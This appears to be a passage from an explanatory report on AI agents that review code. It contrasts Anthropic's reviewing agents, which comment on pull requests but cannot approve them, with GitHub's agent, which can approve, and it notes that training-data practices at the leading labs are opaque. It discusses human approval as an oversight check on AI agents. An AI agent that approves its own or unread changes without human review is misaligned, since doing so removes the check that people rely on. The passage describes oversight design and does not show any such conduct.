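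Anthropic also uses reviewing agents on its own software. According to *Who Approved This?*, they comment on nearly every internal pull request but cannot approve them, whereas GitHub's reviewing agent can. Requiring a person's approval preserves a second check, provided that person reads the code as well as the agent's comments.

*Seed-Coder* criticizes the leading laboratories for disclosing so little about their training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these laboratories also use waiting periods or check signatures when they choose public fixes.
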